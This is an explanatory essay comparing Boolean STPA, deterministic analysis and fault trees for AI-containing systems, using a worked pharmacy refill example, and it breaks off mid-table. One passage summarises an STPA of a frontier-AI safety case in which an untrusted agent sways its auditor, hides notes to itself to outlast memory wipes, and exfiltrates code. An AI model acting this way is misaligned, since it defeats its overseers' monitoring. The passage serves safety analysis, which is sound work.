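# Binary and probabilistic representations of AI failure in hazard analysis

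## Hazards, failures and chance in a system with an AI model

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, analysts work out how a system could do harm, and what would prevent it, before the system goes into use. The methods were developed around aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, where a valve or a relay mostly either works or does not. That description fits a large language model badly, because the model can handle a request correctly many times and then get the same request wrong. The analyst has to decide whether to record such a failure as something that can happen, as a yes-or-no event with a probability attached, or as part of a distribution over all possible outcomes. The choice affects which dangers the analysis reveals and how much it helps someone who must decide whether to deploy the system.

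In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a pharmacy chain uses a prescription-refill assistant to handle one million renewal requests a year. A call to a language model reads each request and the patient's record, then drafts an order. The draft contains a wrong dose once in 1,000 requests. Two checks follow. A second model call reviews the draft and misses 1 in 10 wrong doses, a rate the developers measured by planting errors in drafts and counting how many it missed. A fixed dose-range filter, which is ordinary code with a table of permitted doses, misses 1 in 5. An agent (software in which a model chooses the actions) then sends the order to the pharmacy. Once in a million requests, the agent uses a route that skips both checks. In a typical year, the assistant therefore produces about 1,000 wrong drafts and about one unchecked order.

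### Loss, hazard, failure, barrier and risk

A loss is an outcome people want to avoid, here an injury to a patient. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as a wrong dose on its way to a patient. A failure is the inability of a system to perform a required function within specified limits, a definition that Khlaaf (2023) takes from a software-engineering standard in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. A barrier is a check, filter or person that can stop a failure from becoming a loss. The second model call and the dose-range filter are barriers, and so is a pharmacist who happens to double-check.

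Hazards and failures do not always occur together. If the assistant renews a dose that the patient's kidneys can no longer clear, there is a hazard even though every part has met its specification. Khlaaf makes this point against AI developers who treat a system as safe once it does what they intended. An assistant that wrongly refuses one request in twenty, on the other hand, fails often but mostly does little harm. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes reliability, which concerns how often a system fails, from safety, which concerns the failures with catastrophic consequences.

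What counts as a failure also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a chain that can start with a gap in the training data. The gap leaves a weakness in the model, a particular input triggers the weakness, and the model produces an erroneous output. Burton speaks of a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for that output and an unsafe action can follow. By this definition, a wrong draft that the filter stops is an error of the model but not a failure of the assistant. It is simpler to say that the drafting call failed and that the filter held as a barrier.

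Risk brings in likelihood and consequence. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

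For the refill assistant, one scenario might be a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner that passes both checks, with severe bleeding as the damage. In another, the filter might block a correct order, so a patient waits a day. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They also hold that safeguards, their word for barriers, can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

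Kaplan and Garrick answer the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete by adding an entry called "other". They give it a probability based on the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. This entry does not show what the missing scenarios are. The unchecked route in the refill assistant could well be one of them, because an analyst who thinks only about wrong drafts and missed checks will leave it out.

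### Three things that "probability of failure" can mean

With a language model, the probability in a triplet can refer to the arrival of requests, the model's sampling, or the analyst's ignorance.

Reliability engineers call the mix of requests that a system receives in use its operational profile. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers trained models that always give the same response to the same input, such as an image detector on an aircraft. Such a model is either right or wrong on each input, so the only element of chance is which input comes next. Pai's probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs on which the model is wrong.

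A language model adds chance of its own. It writes by drawing each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so that two drafts for one request can differ. Let P(x) be the probability that request x arrives, and q(x) the probability that a fresh draft for x is wrong. The failure rate per request is then

p = Σₓ P(x) q(x)

and Pai's definition is the special case in which every q(x) is either 0 or 1.

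Setting the temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from its most probable word, to zero is not enough in practice to get back to that case. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the result. On most servers that order depends on the batch size, the number of requests being processed together, so other people's requests can change a patient's draft. The arithmetic can be written so that batch size no longer matters, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system that offers this as an option. This determines which requests fail but does not correct any failures, and a patient who words the same request differently has sent a different x.

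Even at the same failure rate, it matters a great deal in practice how much of the chance comes from the requests and how much from the sampling. One version of the assistant might always err on a drug sold in two strengths, which accounts for 1 request in 1,000, and never err otherwise. Another might err on every request with probability 1 in 1,000. Both have p = 0.001. In the first version, the same patients get a wrong draft month after month, a second attempt doesn't help, and a developer who finds the cause can remove it. In the second, a second attempt is nearly always right, and there is no bad class of requests to find. The failure that most troubles analysts, where the assistant gets a request right many times and then wrong, requires a q(x) between 0 and 1.

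Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the arithmetic for telling such cases apart. If A is the score on a question x and ε stands for the sampling, then

Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A])

The first term on the right is variation between questions, and the second is variation between answers to the same question. If a wrong draft scores 1 and a right one 0, the two terms sum to p(1 − p), or 0.000999, for both versions of the assistant. For the two-strengths fault, all of this variation is between requests, while for the evenly spread fault it is all between drafts. Counting failures in one draft per request therefore cannot distinguish the two faults, but repeatedly drafting answers to the same requests can. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, variation between answers to the same question was typically the larger term. That result does not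 directly apply to the failure rate of a single model, because comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

The analyst is also uncertain about the rate itself. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. An analyst who is asked what share of 10,000 coin tosses will come up heads answers with a curve over the possible shares, which Kaplan and Garrick call the probability of a frequency. The mean of that curve is the analyst's number for the chance of heads on the next toss.

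Chance and uncertainty about the failure rate affect the yearly total differently. If the assistant's rate were known to be 1 in 1,000, and requests failed independently, the number of wrong drafts would fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of years. If the analyst instead thinks rates of 0.5 and 1.5 in 1,000 are equally likely, the probability that the next request fails is still 1 in 1,000, but the yearly total will be either about 500 or about 1,500, and almost certainly not 1,000. Testing reduces uncertainty about the rate, though slowly when failures are rare, but it doesn't reduce the random variation that remains once the rate is known.

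The uncertainty about rates is large for AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute it to the shortage of historical data and to the fact that nobody designed the models' inner workings by hand. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from a set of plausible curves instead of a single one and report the range of conclusions that the set allows. Their method assumes that every task begins in a fresh session, so it would not cover an assistant that carries memory between requests.

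### From a graded output to a yes-or-no event

So far "wrong dose" has passed for a plain fact about a draft. What the model actually produces is a number of milligrams, which may be off by a little or a lot, and somebody has to supply a test that sorts every draft into pass or fail. Software testers call the source of that verdict a test oracle. Burton gives the test a general form. The developer writes down assumptions A about the inputs and a guarantee G about the outputs, and requires of the system M that

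for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The guarantee may allow bounded deviations from the correct answer. The measured failure rate is the share of tested inputs that break the guarantee, counting only inputs that meet the assumptions. A developer can lower the rate by loosening the guarantee or by deciding that illegible requests do not meet the assumptions.

Suppose that among one million drafts, 3,000 state a dose different from the one prescribed, 1,000 are off by more than 10 per cent, and 40 state at least double the prescribed dose. The same model's failure rate is then 3 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 25,000, depending on the cut-off. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve keeps all of this information because it plots how often damage reaches or exceeds each level, whereas a yes-or-no event records only one point on the curve.

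The cut-off also changes the figures for the barriers. A dose-range filter will catch most doubled doses but miss many that are 15 per cent too high, because these often stay inside the permitted range. A miss rate of 1 in 5 therefore applies to only one definition of "wrong", and an analyst who multiplies it by a drafting error rate measured under another definition gets a meaningless result.

Sometimes the design itself determines how many errors count as a failure. In Pai's example, a system warns pilots of no-entry signs on the ground. A camera takes a series of twelve images, and the software confirms a sign once it has detected it in a required number of them. Missing the sign in a single image is then not a component failure, but missing it in too many is. Raising the required number makes the system more likely to miss a real sign.

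More testing does not determine where the cut-off should be. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which shrinks as samples accumulate within a test design, from the effects of fixed choices such as scoring method and temperature, which more samples do not reduce. It recommends reporting how much the result changes with those choices alongside the estimate.

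### Random failures and systematic failures

Safety engineers divided failures into two kinds, random and systematic, long before language models existed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as a relay wearing out. A systematic failure, such as one caused by a coding error, follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. The division is imprecise even for hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found the definition of random failure incomplete because stray photons can flip a bit in memory without any hardware wearing out.

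Engineers assign rates to random hardware failures, which they can estimate by counting breakdowns, but they manage software faults through the development process. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) says that IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out probabilities of systematic failure and instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of a component's fitness for a given safety function. Pai describes a similar approach in civil aviation, where hardware failures have numerical limits, such as one in 1,000 flight hours for a failure with minor effects, and software must be developed more rigorously as the severity of the possible harm rises.

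Khlaaf would address AI failures through process, arguing that techniques that assume random failures, such as fault trees, do not suit AI systems because measuring random failures does not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* presents the opposing argument. Software that fails on an input will always fail on it, but the inputs may arrive at random, in which case the failures do too, and statistics apply. The two positions are partly compatible. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 does not show that the wrong doses cluster on one drug, so someone has to look for the cause, as Khlaaf wants. But even a careful study of the design does not show a reviewer whether to expect ten wrong drafts a year or ten thousand.

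A sampled model's failures do not fit neatly into either class, random hardware failure or systematic failure. They are not random hardware failures, because nothing in the model wears out and replacing it with a fresh copy, which has the same weights, achieves nothing. But a request that yields 999 correct drafts and then a wrong one also lacks the deterministic link that defines a systematic failure. It seems best to separate the probability of a wrong draft from the outcome of each run, which is random. The weights, the prompt and the settings fix this probability, q(x), for a given request, and only a change to the design will alter it, so it behaves like a systematic property.

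Reliability engineers call the failure rate per request the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508 uses nearly the same name for a different quantity, the average unavailability of equipment, which is in effect the share of time during which the equipment cannot act. The standard's targets for this quantity range from below 1 in 10 at its lowest safety level to below 1 in 10,000 at its highest. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* points out that software which runs and gives a wrong answer has been available throughout. The refill assistant could therefore have zero unavailability and still draft 1,000 wrong doses a year.

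Standards bodies do not yet have adequate safety methods for all AI technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical adoption of an international technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards suffice, extra methods can make up the shortfall, or no adequate methods are known. Deep learning models are expected to fall mostly into the last two classes. A set of worked examples for a further specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

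Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations each combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. For a system like the refill assistant, an analyst can choose from three main representations. A Boolean hazard model marks each hazard or unsafe action as possible or excluded, with no probability. A fault tree is a diagram that shows how yes-or-no failures, each with a probability, combine through AND and OR gates to produce one unwanted system-level outcome, called the top event. Probabilistic risk propagation carries probabilities or whole distributions through a model of the system to calculate the probability and size of losses.

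## Boolean models, in which a hazard is either possible or excluded

In a Boolean hazard model, every hazard the analyst marks as possible needs a measure to prevent it. Engineers in aviation, rail, car-making and defence use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which takes this approach, and Khlaaf has proposed it for AI systems. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: state the losses and hazards, model how the parts of the system control one another, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how those actions could occur.

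### STPA on the refill assistant

Stakeholders first choose the losses they want to avoid. For the refill assistant, these might be harm to a patient (L-1) and loss of public trust in the pharmacy chain (L-2). A loss may not mention a component or a cause, so "the model invents a dose" would not qualify.

For Leveson and Thomas, a state of the system counts as a hazard if it will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Two hazards will do for the assistant:

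- H-1: a dose that is wrong for the patient is on its way to them (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: a patient's medicine runs out while a valid renewal waits (L-1, L-2).

The words "worst-case" mean that a state can be a hazard even when it causes no harm. In Leveson and Thomas's example, a chemical plant that releases toxic material is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the material away from the town. Similarly, H-1 remains a hazard even if most wrong doses do no damage and many patients notice that the tablets look different. An STPA analyst assumes that the wind blows towards the town, whereas a probabilistic analyst would want to know how often it does.

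Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. H-1 becomes the rule that no wrong dose may be sent to a patient. A second constraint requires staff to detect any wrong dose that is sent anyway and stop it before the patient takes it. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a technical solution this early because doing so can hide better ones.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what can give commands to whom, and what information comes back. In the refill assistant, the agent sends orders to the pharmacy, and the reviewing call and the dose-range filter can each block an order. The developers sit above these components, writing the prompts and maintaining the table of permitted doses. An arrow means only that a command or report can travel that way, not that anyone will act on it. Drawing the arrows can expose a flaw immediately. Here, no arrow runs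 from the pharmacy back to the developers, so a pharmacist who catches a wrong dose cannot tell the people who could correct the cause.

For every control action, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends an order | No order goes out although the patient's supply is ending (H-2) | An order with a wrong dose goes out (H-1) | An order goes out before both checks have finished (H-1) | Not applicable: sending is a single act |
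| Filter blocks an order | A wrong dose passes (H-1) | The filter stops a correct order (H-2) | The block arrives after the pharmacy has dispensed (H-1) | The block stays on after a doctor has confirmed the dose (H-2) |

The unchecked route is easy to overlook, but it appears in the third cell of the first row because the analyst has to consider timing for every action, however rarely the timing goes wrong. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into software that uses language models to draft an STPA. Their program creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type, but none for a probability. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

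In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the reviewing call times out, and the agent tries again over an older connection to the pharmacy, which the developers left open after testing. The order then arrives unchecked, though every part has worked as specified: the agent delivered the order, the connection accepted it, and both checks handled everything that reached them. The analyst also looks for cases where a correct command has no effect, such as when the pharmacy's software ignores a block. Analysts used to have less guidance for this step than for the earlier ones. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps.

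The analyst derives more specific constraints from these scenarios without using any probabilities. The pharmacy's software must refuse any order without a valid approval from both checks, and a pharmacist must sign off the dose before anyone dispenses it. Each entry traces back to one or more losses, which stakeholders can rank by importance, and this ranking is the only ordering the method provides. "An order with a wrong dose goes out" and "an order goes out before both checks have finished" both trace to H-1, so they rank equally.

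### Surviving a fixed list of accidents

Nuclear engineers reach yes-or-no verdicts by a different procedure, deterministic safety analysis. They list credible accidents and show by calculation that the plant withstands each one. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) explains the procedure.

The list has to cover all credible failures, including equipment faults, operators' mistakes and damage from fires or earthquakes. Each event includes any failures it would cause, so if part of the electrical supply fails, the analyst assumes that everything it powers is off. For many accidents, the analyst also assumes one unrelated failure (the single failure criterion), picks unfavourable starting conditions and simulates the plant's response. The design passes if the results meet acceptance criteria that the regulator has approved.

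The same test can be applied to the refill assistant. One event on the list could be a draft whose dose is 15 per cent too high, with the reviewing call as the additional failure. The filter is then the only check left, and the design fails because the filter often passes errors of that size. Requiring a pharmacist's sign-off fixes this if the analyst is willing to count on the pharmacist. If the event is instead a wrong draft that takes the unchecked route, the pharmacist is the only check, and the additional failure removes that check too, so the developers have to close the route. The test uses no miss rates because it treats each barrier as either working or not working.

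Probability still plays a part in deciding which accidents are credible. The IAEA wants analysts to sort events into categories by frequency and to justify the sorting with probabilistic analysis. Analysts usually leave events of very low frequency off the list, and the cut-off depends on the plant's safety targets. They may also remove an event that can happen only during a very brief phase of operation if a quantitative assessment confirms that it adds negligibly to the overall risk. An engineer can therefore add an event without a number but often needs one to remove it. For the refill assistant, it would also matter whether that number was a rate per request or per year. At a million requests a year, a rate of one in a million requests, which a cut-off might exclude, means about one unchecked order every year.

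A language model creates a further difficulty because nobody can prove from its weights that it will never draft a tenfold overdose, whereas a reactor's designers can calculate how hot the fuel will get. Touzet and colleagues see the opacity of current AI as an obstacle to deterministic guarantees and call for research into AI components whose behaviour engineers can prove. Until those exist, a firm guarantee for the refill assistant can cover only the ordinary code around the model, such as the rule that blocks unapproved orders.

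### STPA applied to advanced AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined safety frameworks published by AI companies and found that they describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of finding hazards. To see what STPA would add, Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the sketch, an AI company lets a language-model agent run experiments on its confidential code without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Other models and a human auditor watch for attempts to smuggle the code out.

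Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. Mylius developed full loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one, the responsible team detects a theft in progress but delays the shutdown, because the company wants its research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the auditor to pass suspicious work, which is possible because the agent's text reaches the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's decisions. The remaining two concern the agent's memory, which the surrounding software is supposed to wipe between tasks. In one, a bug makes the wipe ineffective and nobody verifies that it worked. In the other, the agent hides notes to itself in files that it has permission to edit.

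These findings are useful, especially the delayed shutdown, which a test of the model would never reveal. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but allows that other systematic methods might have found them too. The evidence supports little beyond that, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, the system existed only on paper, and no second team analysed it by another method. Mylius also suggests using the recorded links to hazards to decide which problems to treat first. The links hardly help here, because three of the four unsafe control actions link to 12 of the 18 hazards each, and the fourth links to 10.

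Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the method for a more general purpose. STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, treats safety as keeping a system within its constraints, so an accident is by definition a loss of control. Barrett and colleagues consider the simplest arrangement they can, a human overseeing a working system that contains an AI. They examine each part of the control loop in turn and note how features of AI could break it. The human may depend on the system too heavily to switch it off, or may react too slowly. The human may also misunderstand the AI, for instance by believing that its training rewarded one goal when it rewarded another and no test distinguished the two.

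The result is a table of prompts that analysts can use when they write loss scenarios for particular systems. Engineers can read it from effect to cause to search for hazards, and people choosing safeguards or writing regulation can read it from cause to effect. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents scan chat messages for bomb threats, and many of the rows applied. They did not compare it with any other framework or cover systems with several interacting AI agents. They also point out that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

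### The case for leaving numbers out

Leveson and Thomas's main argument is that many accidents involve no broken part. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and they sent false signals as the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On a moving ferry, the device worked as designed and disabled the cars, which brought the ferry system to a standstill until tow trucks arrived. An analyst cannot estimate the probability of such accidents by multiplying component failure rates, because no component failed.

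They add that failure probabilities make sense only for events that happen at random, and that software and people do not behave that way. This argument is much less convincing for a language model than for a lander, because a language model's failure rate per request has a clear meaning. The point about interactions still applies to language models. The older connection to the pharmacy is the same kind of flaw as the lander's missing requirement, and no measurement of the drafting call would reveal it.

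A different argument concerns the list of outcomes. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, write the conventional measure of risk as

R = Σ fᵢ cᵢ, summed over every adverse event i in a set W

where fᵢ is the event's frequency per year and cᵢ its consequence. The sum requires a complete set W, and for a new and open-ended technology nobody can write one down. Adversaries make matters worse because they adapt. If someone discovers a wording that sends the refill assistant down its unchecked route, the rate of one in a million no longer applies to that person, who can take the route every time.

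Instead of the sum, Gutfraind and Bier offer more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, such as safety margins, several dissimilar filters in a row, and systems that hand over to a human when something looks odd. They cite a trial that aimed to reduce fabricated answers from a system that answered questions from a knowledge base. Reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and another 31 per cent were already in use or had already come up. These percentages don't measure how many fabricated answers the strategies prevented.

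The argument from incomplete lists also counts against Boolean models. A scenario that nobody thought of is missing from an STPA table just as it is missing from W, and Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry at least keeps a place for it in a probabilistic analysis. Margins and fail-safe designs are a better answer because they can work against events that nobody listed, but an engineer who estimates probabilities can use them too.

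Mylius argues that qualitative expert judgement may be the best method available where evidence is sparse and the possible harm severe. Gutfraind and Bier agree but expect the balance to shift towards probabilistic methods, which may reduce risk more cheaply as data accumulate. The refill assistant already has enough data for some estimates. With a million requests a year and a test of planted errors, its developers can estimate how often drafts are wrong and how often the reviewing call misses the errors, but they have no comparable basis for estimating how often an attacker will find the unchecked route.

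### Comparing risks and treating dependencies

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, accepts qualitative judgement where the right action is obvious or an emergency leaves no time, but objects to it for complex systems. According to the essay, people who describe risks only in words cannot compare them rationally when money or staff are limited, do not deal systematically with events that make one another more likely, and tend to mix facts with their own wishes and fears.

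Both objections apply to the refill assistant. Suppose the pharmacy chain can afford to close the unchecked route or improve the filter, but not both. The STPA table provides no grounds for choosing, since both problems lead to H-1. By rough estimate, one order a year goes unchecked, and if drafts on that route are no worse than the rest, one in 1,000 of those is wrong. The route then delivers a wrong dose about once in a thousand years. Of the 1,000 wrong drafts a year that are checked, the reviewing call misses 100, and if the filter misses a fifth of those, 20 wrong doses a year reach the pharmacy. The chain should improve the filter first, unless closing the route costs very little or an attacker is likely to find it.

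The figure of 20 holds only if the two checks miss different kinds of error. A dose that is slightly too high may look plausible to the reviewing call and also fall within the filter's permitted range. If the filter passes everything that the reviewing call misses, the total is 100 wrong doses a year. Paté-Cornell's criticism about dependencies is only partly fair to STPA here, because a good analyst would write this loss scenario. But the scenario doesn't include an estimate of how often both checks miss the same error, and without one nobody can tell whether to expect 20 wrong doses a year or 100.

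Paté-Cornell responds to the complaint that the data do not exist by arguing that analysts without a long record of accidents can base a probability on tests, expert judgement and experience with similar equipment. The analysts of the first nuclear power plants, for example, drew on experience with the US Navy's submarine reactors. This answers the objection about sparse data better than the one about interactions, because experts can put a probability on a scenario only after somebody has described it.

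Probability estimates can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. This is evidence against the manufacturer's calculation, but a weak argument against calculating a probability at all. Two weeks of service were enough to cast serious doubt on the claim because it included a number. The same malfunctions would not have contradicted a statement that venting was possible.

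### Whether a Boolean model errs on the safe side

A Boolean model treats a one-in-a-million event the same as a daily one, which is cautious as long as "possible" means "must be prevented". The analyst then places a constraint on the unchecked route even though it would deliver a wrong dose only once in a thousand years, and doesn't first have to convince anyone how often that would happen. The drawback is that some effort goes into preventing remote dangers.

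Even this kind of caution can fail when reducing one hazard increases another. Blocking every order that looks at all unusual is the surest way to satisfy the constraint against wrong doses, but it leads to hazard H-2 when patients' medicine runs out. A related problem occurs in reactor calculations. Analysts once set every assumption to an unfavourable value, but pessimistic assumptions can cancel one another out or mask an important effect. The IAEA no longer recommends this fully conservative approach except where knowledge and experimental support are limited.

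A Boolean model stops being cautious when an analyst records "not seen in testing" as "excluded". Suppose the developers run 100,000 trial requests and the agent never takes the unchecked route. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of that result is about 90 per cent. If the developers then remove the route from the list, they drop the constraint on an event they should expect every year. Even a crude estimate would have kept the route in the analysis with a small probability. Paté-Cornell notes that people who ignored a rare scenario sometimes explain after the disaster that it was not likely enough to consider, and argues that a decision to ignore a rare but grave event should at least be explicit. An analyst who marks the event "excluded" makes that decision implicitly.

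STPA done properly does not let analysts exclude a hazard just because no one has seen it happen, since they have to consider whether an action could be unsafe in the worst case. People may be tempted to exclude unobserved hazards later, when they revise the analysis or act on it. Barrett and colleagues describe officials who relax safety rules after a period without accidents because they mistake good luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary.

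A gap in the table can mislead in the same way, because the analyst may have missed a hazard. Tetteh and colleagues had their program analyse its own design to test whether it would arrive at eight governance principles they had already derived for such tools. Two strong language models together recovered all eight, and a weaker pair recovered three. Anyone who treated the weaker pair's output as a complete list of what could go wrong would have accidentally excluded the other five.

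Analysts can soundly classify a hazard as "excluded" when the design makes it impossible, as when the pharmacy's software rejects every order without both approvals and no other connection exists. That classification still depends on the code working and on nobody opening a new connection. For the most severe reactor accidents, the IAEA expects engineers who claim to have "practically eliminated" a large radioactive release to support that claim with both deterministic and probabilistic analysis.

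A Boolean analysis of the refill assistant yields the closed route, a channel for reporting errors back to the developers, and a pharmacist's signature on every order. The first two are cheap enough to adopt without further thought, but at one minute per order, signing a million orders a year would take pharmacists nearly 17,000 hours. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support trade-offs of this kind. If 20 wrong doses a year get past the two checks, pharmacists will read 50,000 orders for each one they could catch; if 100 get past, they will read 10,000. The STPA table is the same in both cases, although the chain might reasonably look for a better filter in the first and pay for the signature in the second.

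## Fault trees, which attach probabilities to yes-or-no events

To choose between a better filter and a pharmacist's signature, the pharmacy chain needs to know how many wrong doses get past the checks. A fault tree is one way to calculate this. The analyst works backwards from the top event through its causes to basic events, which need no further explanation and each have a probability. Ruijters and Stoelinga (*Fault tree analysis*, 2015) trace the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it to study a ballistic missile.

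### The tree for a wrong dose

Gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. A voting gate needs at least *k* of its *N* inputs, which would suit an assistant that polled three reviewing calls and followed the majority. The refill assistant needs only AND and OR:

- Wrong dose dispensed (OR gate)
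  - A wrong draft passes both checks (AND gate)
    - D: the draft states a wrong dose (probability 0.001)
    - C: the second model call misses the error (0.1)
    - F: the dose-range filter misses the error (0.2)
  - R: the order takes the route that skips both checks (0.000001)

The analyst leaves out pharmacists who happen to notice an error, since the chain does not yet require them to look. The analyst also counts every order on the unchecked route as a wrong dose, although most drafts on that route are probably right. The second choice is a worst-case convention, and a more realistic tree would put R under an AND gate with D.

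The structure function turns the tree into a formula. Let *d*, *c*, *f* and *r* stand for the four basic events, with the value 1 if the event has occurred and 0 if it has not. A wrong dose goes out whenever

φ(d, c, f, r) = (d ∧ c ∧ f) ∨ r

equals 1, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use an example of nearly the same shape. In Utrecht, members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when they see fish waiting at a lock, and the lock's operator can watch the same pictures. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act.

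A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that is no longer a cut set. The assistant's four events can combine in 16 ways, nine of which lead to a wrong dose. {D, R} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because R alone causes a wrong dose. The only minimal cut sets are {D, C, F} and {R}.

Analysts find minimal cut sets by multiplying out the structure function until it is a list of AND-combinations joined by OR. The assistant's formula already has that form. The more realistic tree's formula, d ∧ ((c ∧ f) ∨ r), becomes (d ∧ c ∧ f) ∨ (d ∧ r), so its minimal cut sets are {D, C, F} and {D, R}. Real trees can be far larger, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) mentions some with more than a million minimal cut sets. For these trees, software skips any set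 whose probability falls below a cut-off such as one in a trillion.

### From cut sets to 21 wrong doses a year

If the events in a minimal cut set are independent, the probability of the set is the product of their probabilities:

P(D, C, F) = 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002

P(R) = 0.000001

The sum is 0.000021, or 2.1 wrong doses per 100,000 requests. At a million requests a year, the chain should expect about 21 wrong doses, of which 20 go undetected through both checks and one bypasses them. In the more realistic tree, {D, R} has a probability of one in a billion, and the expected total is 20.001 a year.

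Adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the risk, because it counts a request twice if both cut sets occur on it. The exact formula subtracts the overlap:

P(top) = 0.00002 + 0.000001 − (0.00002 × 0.000001) = 0.00002099998

The correction amounts to one wrong dose in 50,000 years. Engineers call the plain sum the rare-event approximation, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate method if the cut-set probabilities add up to more than 0.1. The approximation fails in an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, where the probabilities of ten independent cut sets, each 0.1, add up to 1, but the true probability that at least one occurs is 0.65.

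The approximation would also fail for the assistant if the top event were "at least one wrong dose this year", because the sum would be 21, which is not a probability. If requests fail independently, the exact probability is 1 − e⁻²¹, which is within a billionth of 1. Halving the filter's miss rate would prevent about ten wrong doses a year, but the probability of at least one would stay above 99.99 per cent. With this much traffic, the analyst should define the top event for a single request and then multiply by the number of requests.

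### Ranking by structure and ranking by probability

Analysts can read a fault tree qualitatively, using only its gates, or quantitatively, using the probabilities as well. In a qualitative reading, they usually rank the smallest minimal cut sets first because fewer things have to go wrong, so {R} ranks above {D, C, F}. They can also rank individual events by counting how often each one is critical, meaning that its occurrence decides whether the top event happens. R is critical in seven of the eight combinations of the other three events. D is critical in only one of eight, when both checks miss and the order does not take the unchecked route. C and F are also critical in one of eight each.

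The quantitative ranking is the reverse. {R} supplies 1 of the 21 wrong doses a year, or about 5 per cent. A common way to express this is the Fussell-Vesely importance of a basic event *e*, the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing *e*:

FV(e) = (sum of P(M) over all minimal cut sets M that contain e) / P(top)

The value is about 5 per cent for R and 95 per cent for each of the other three, which belong to the same cut set. Another measure, risk achievement worth, shows how much the probability of the top event would increase if a basic event were certain to occur.

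| Basic event | Critical in how many of 8 combinations | Fussell-Vesely importance | Probability of a wrong dose if the event were certain |
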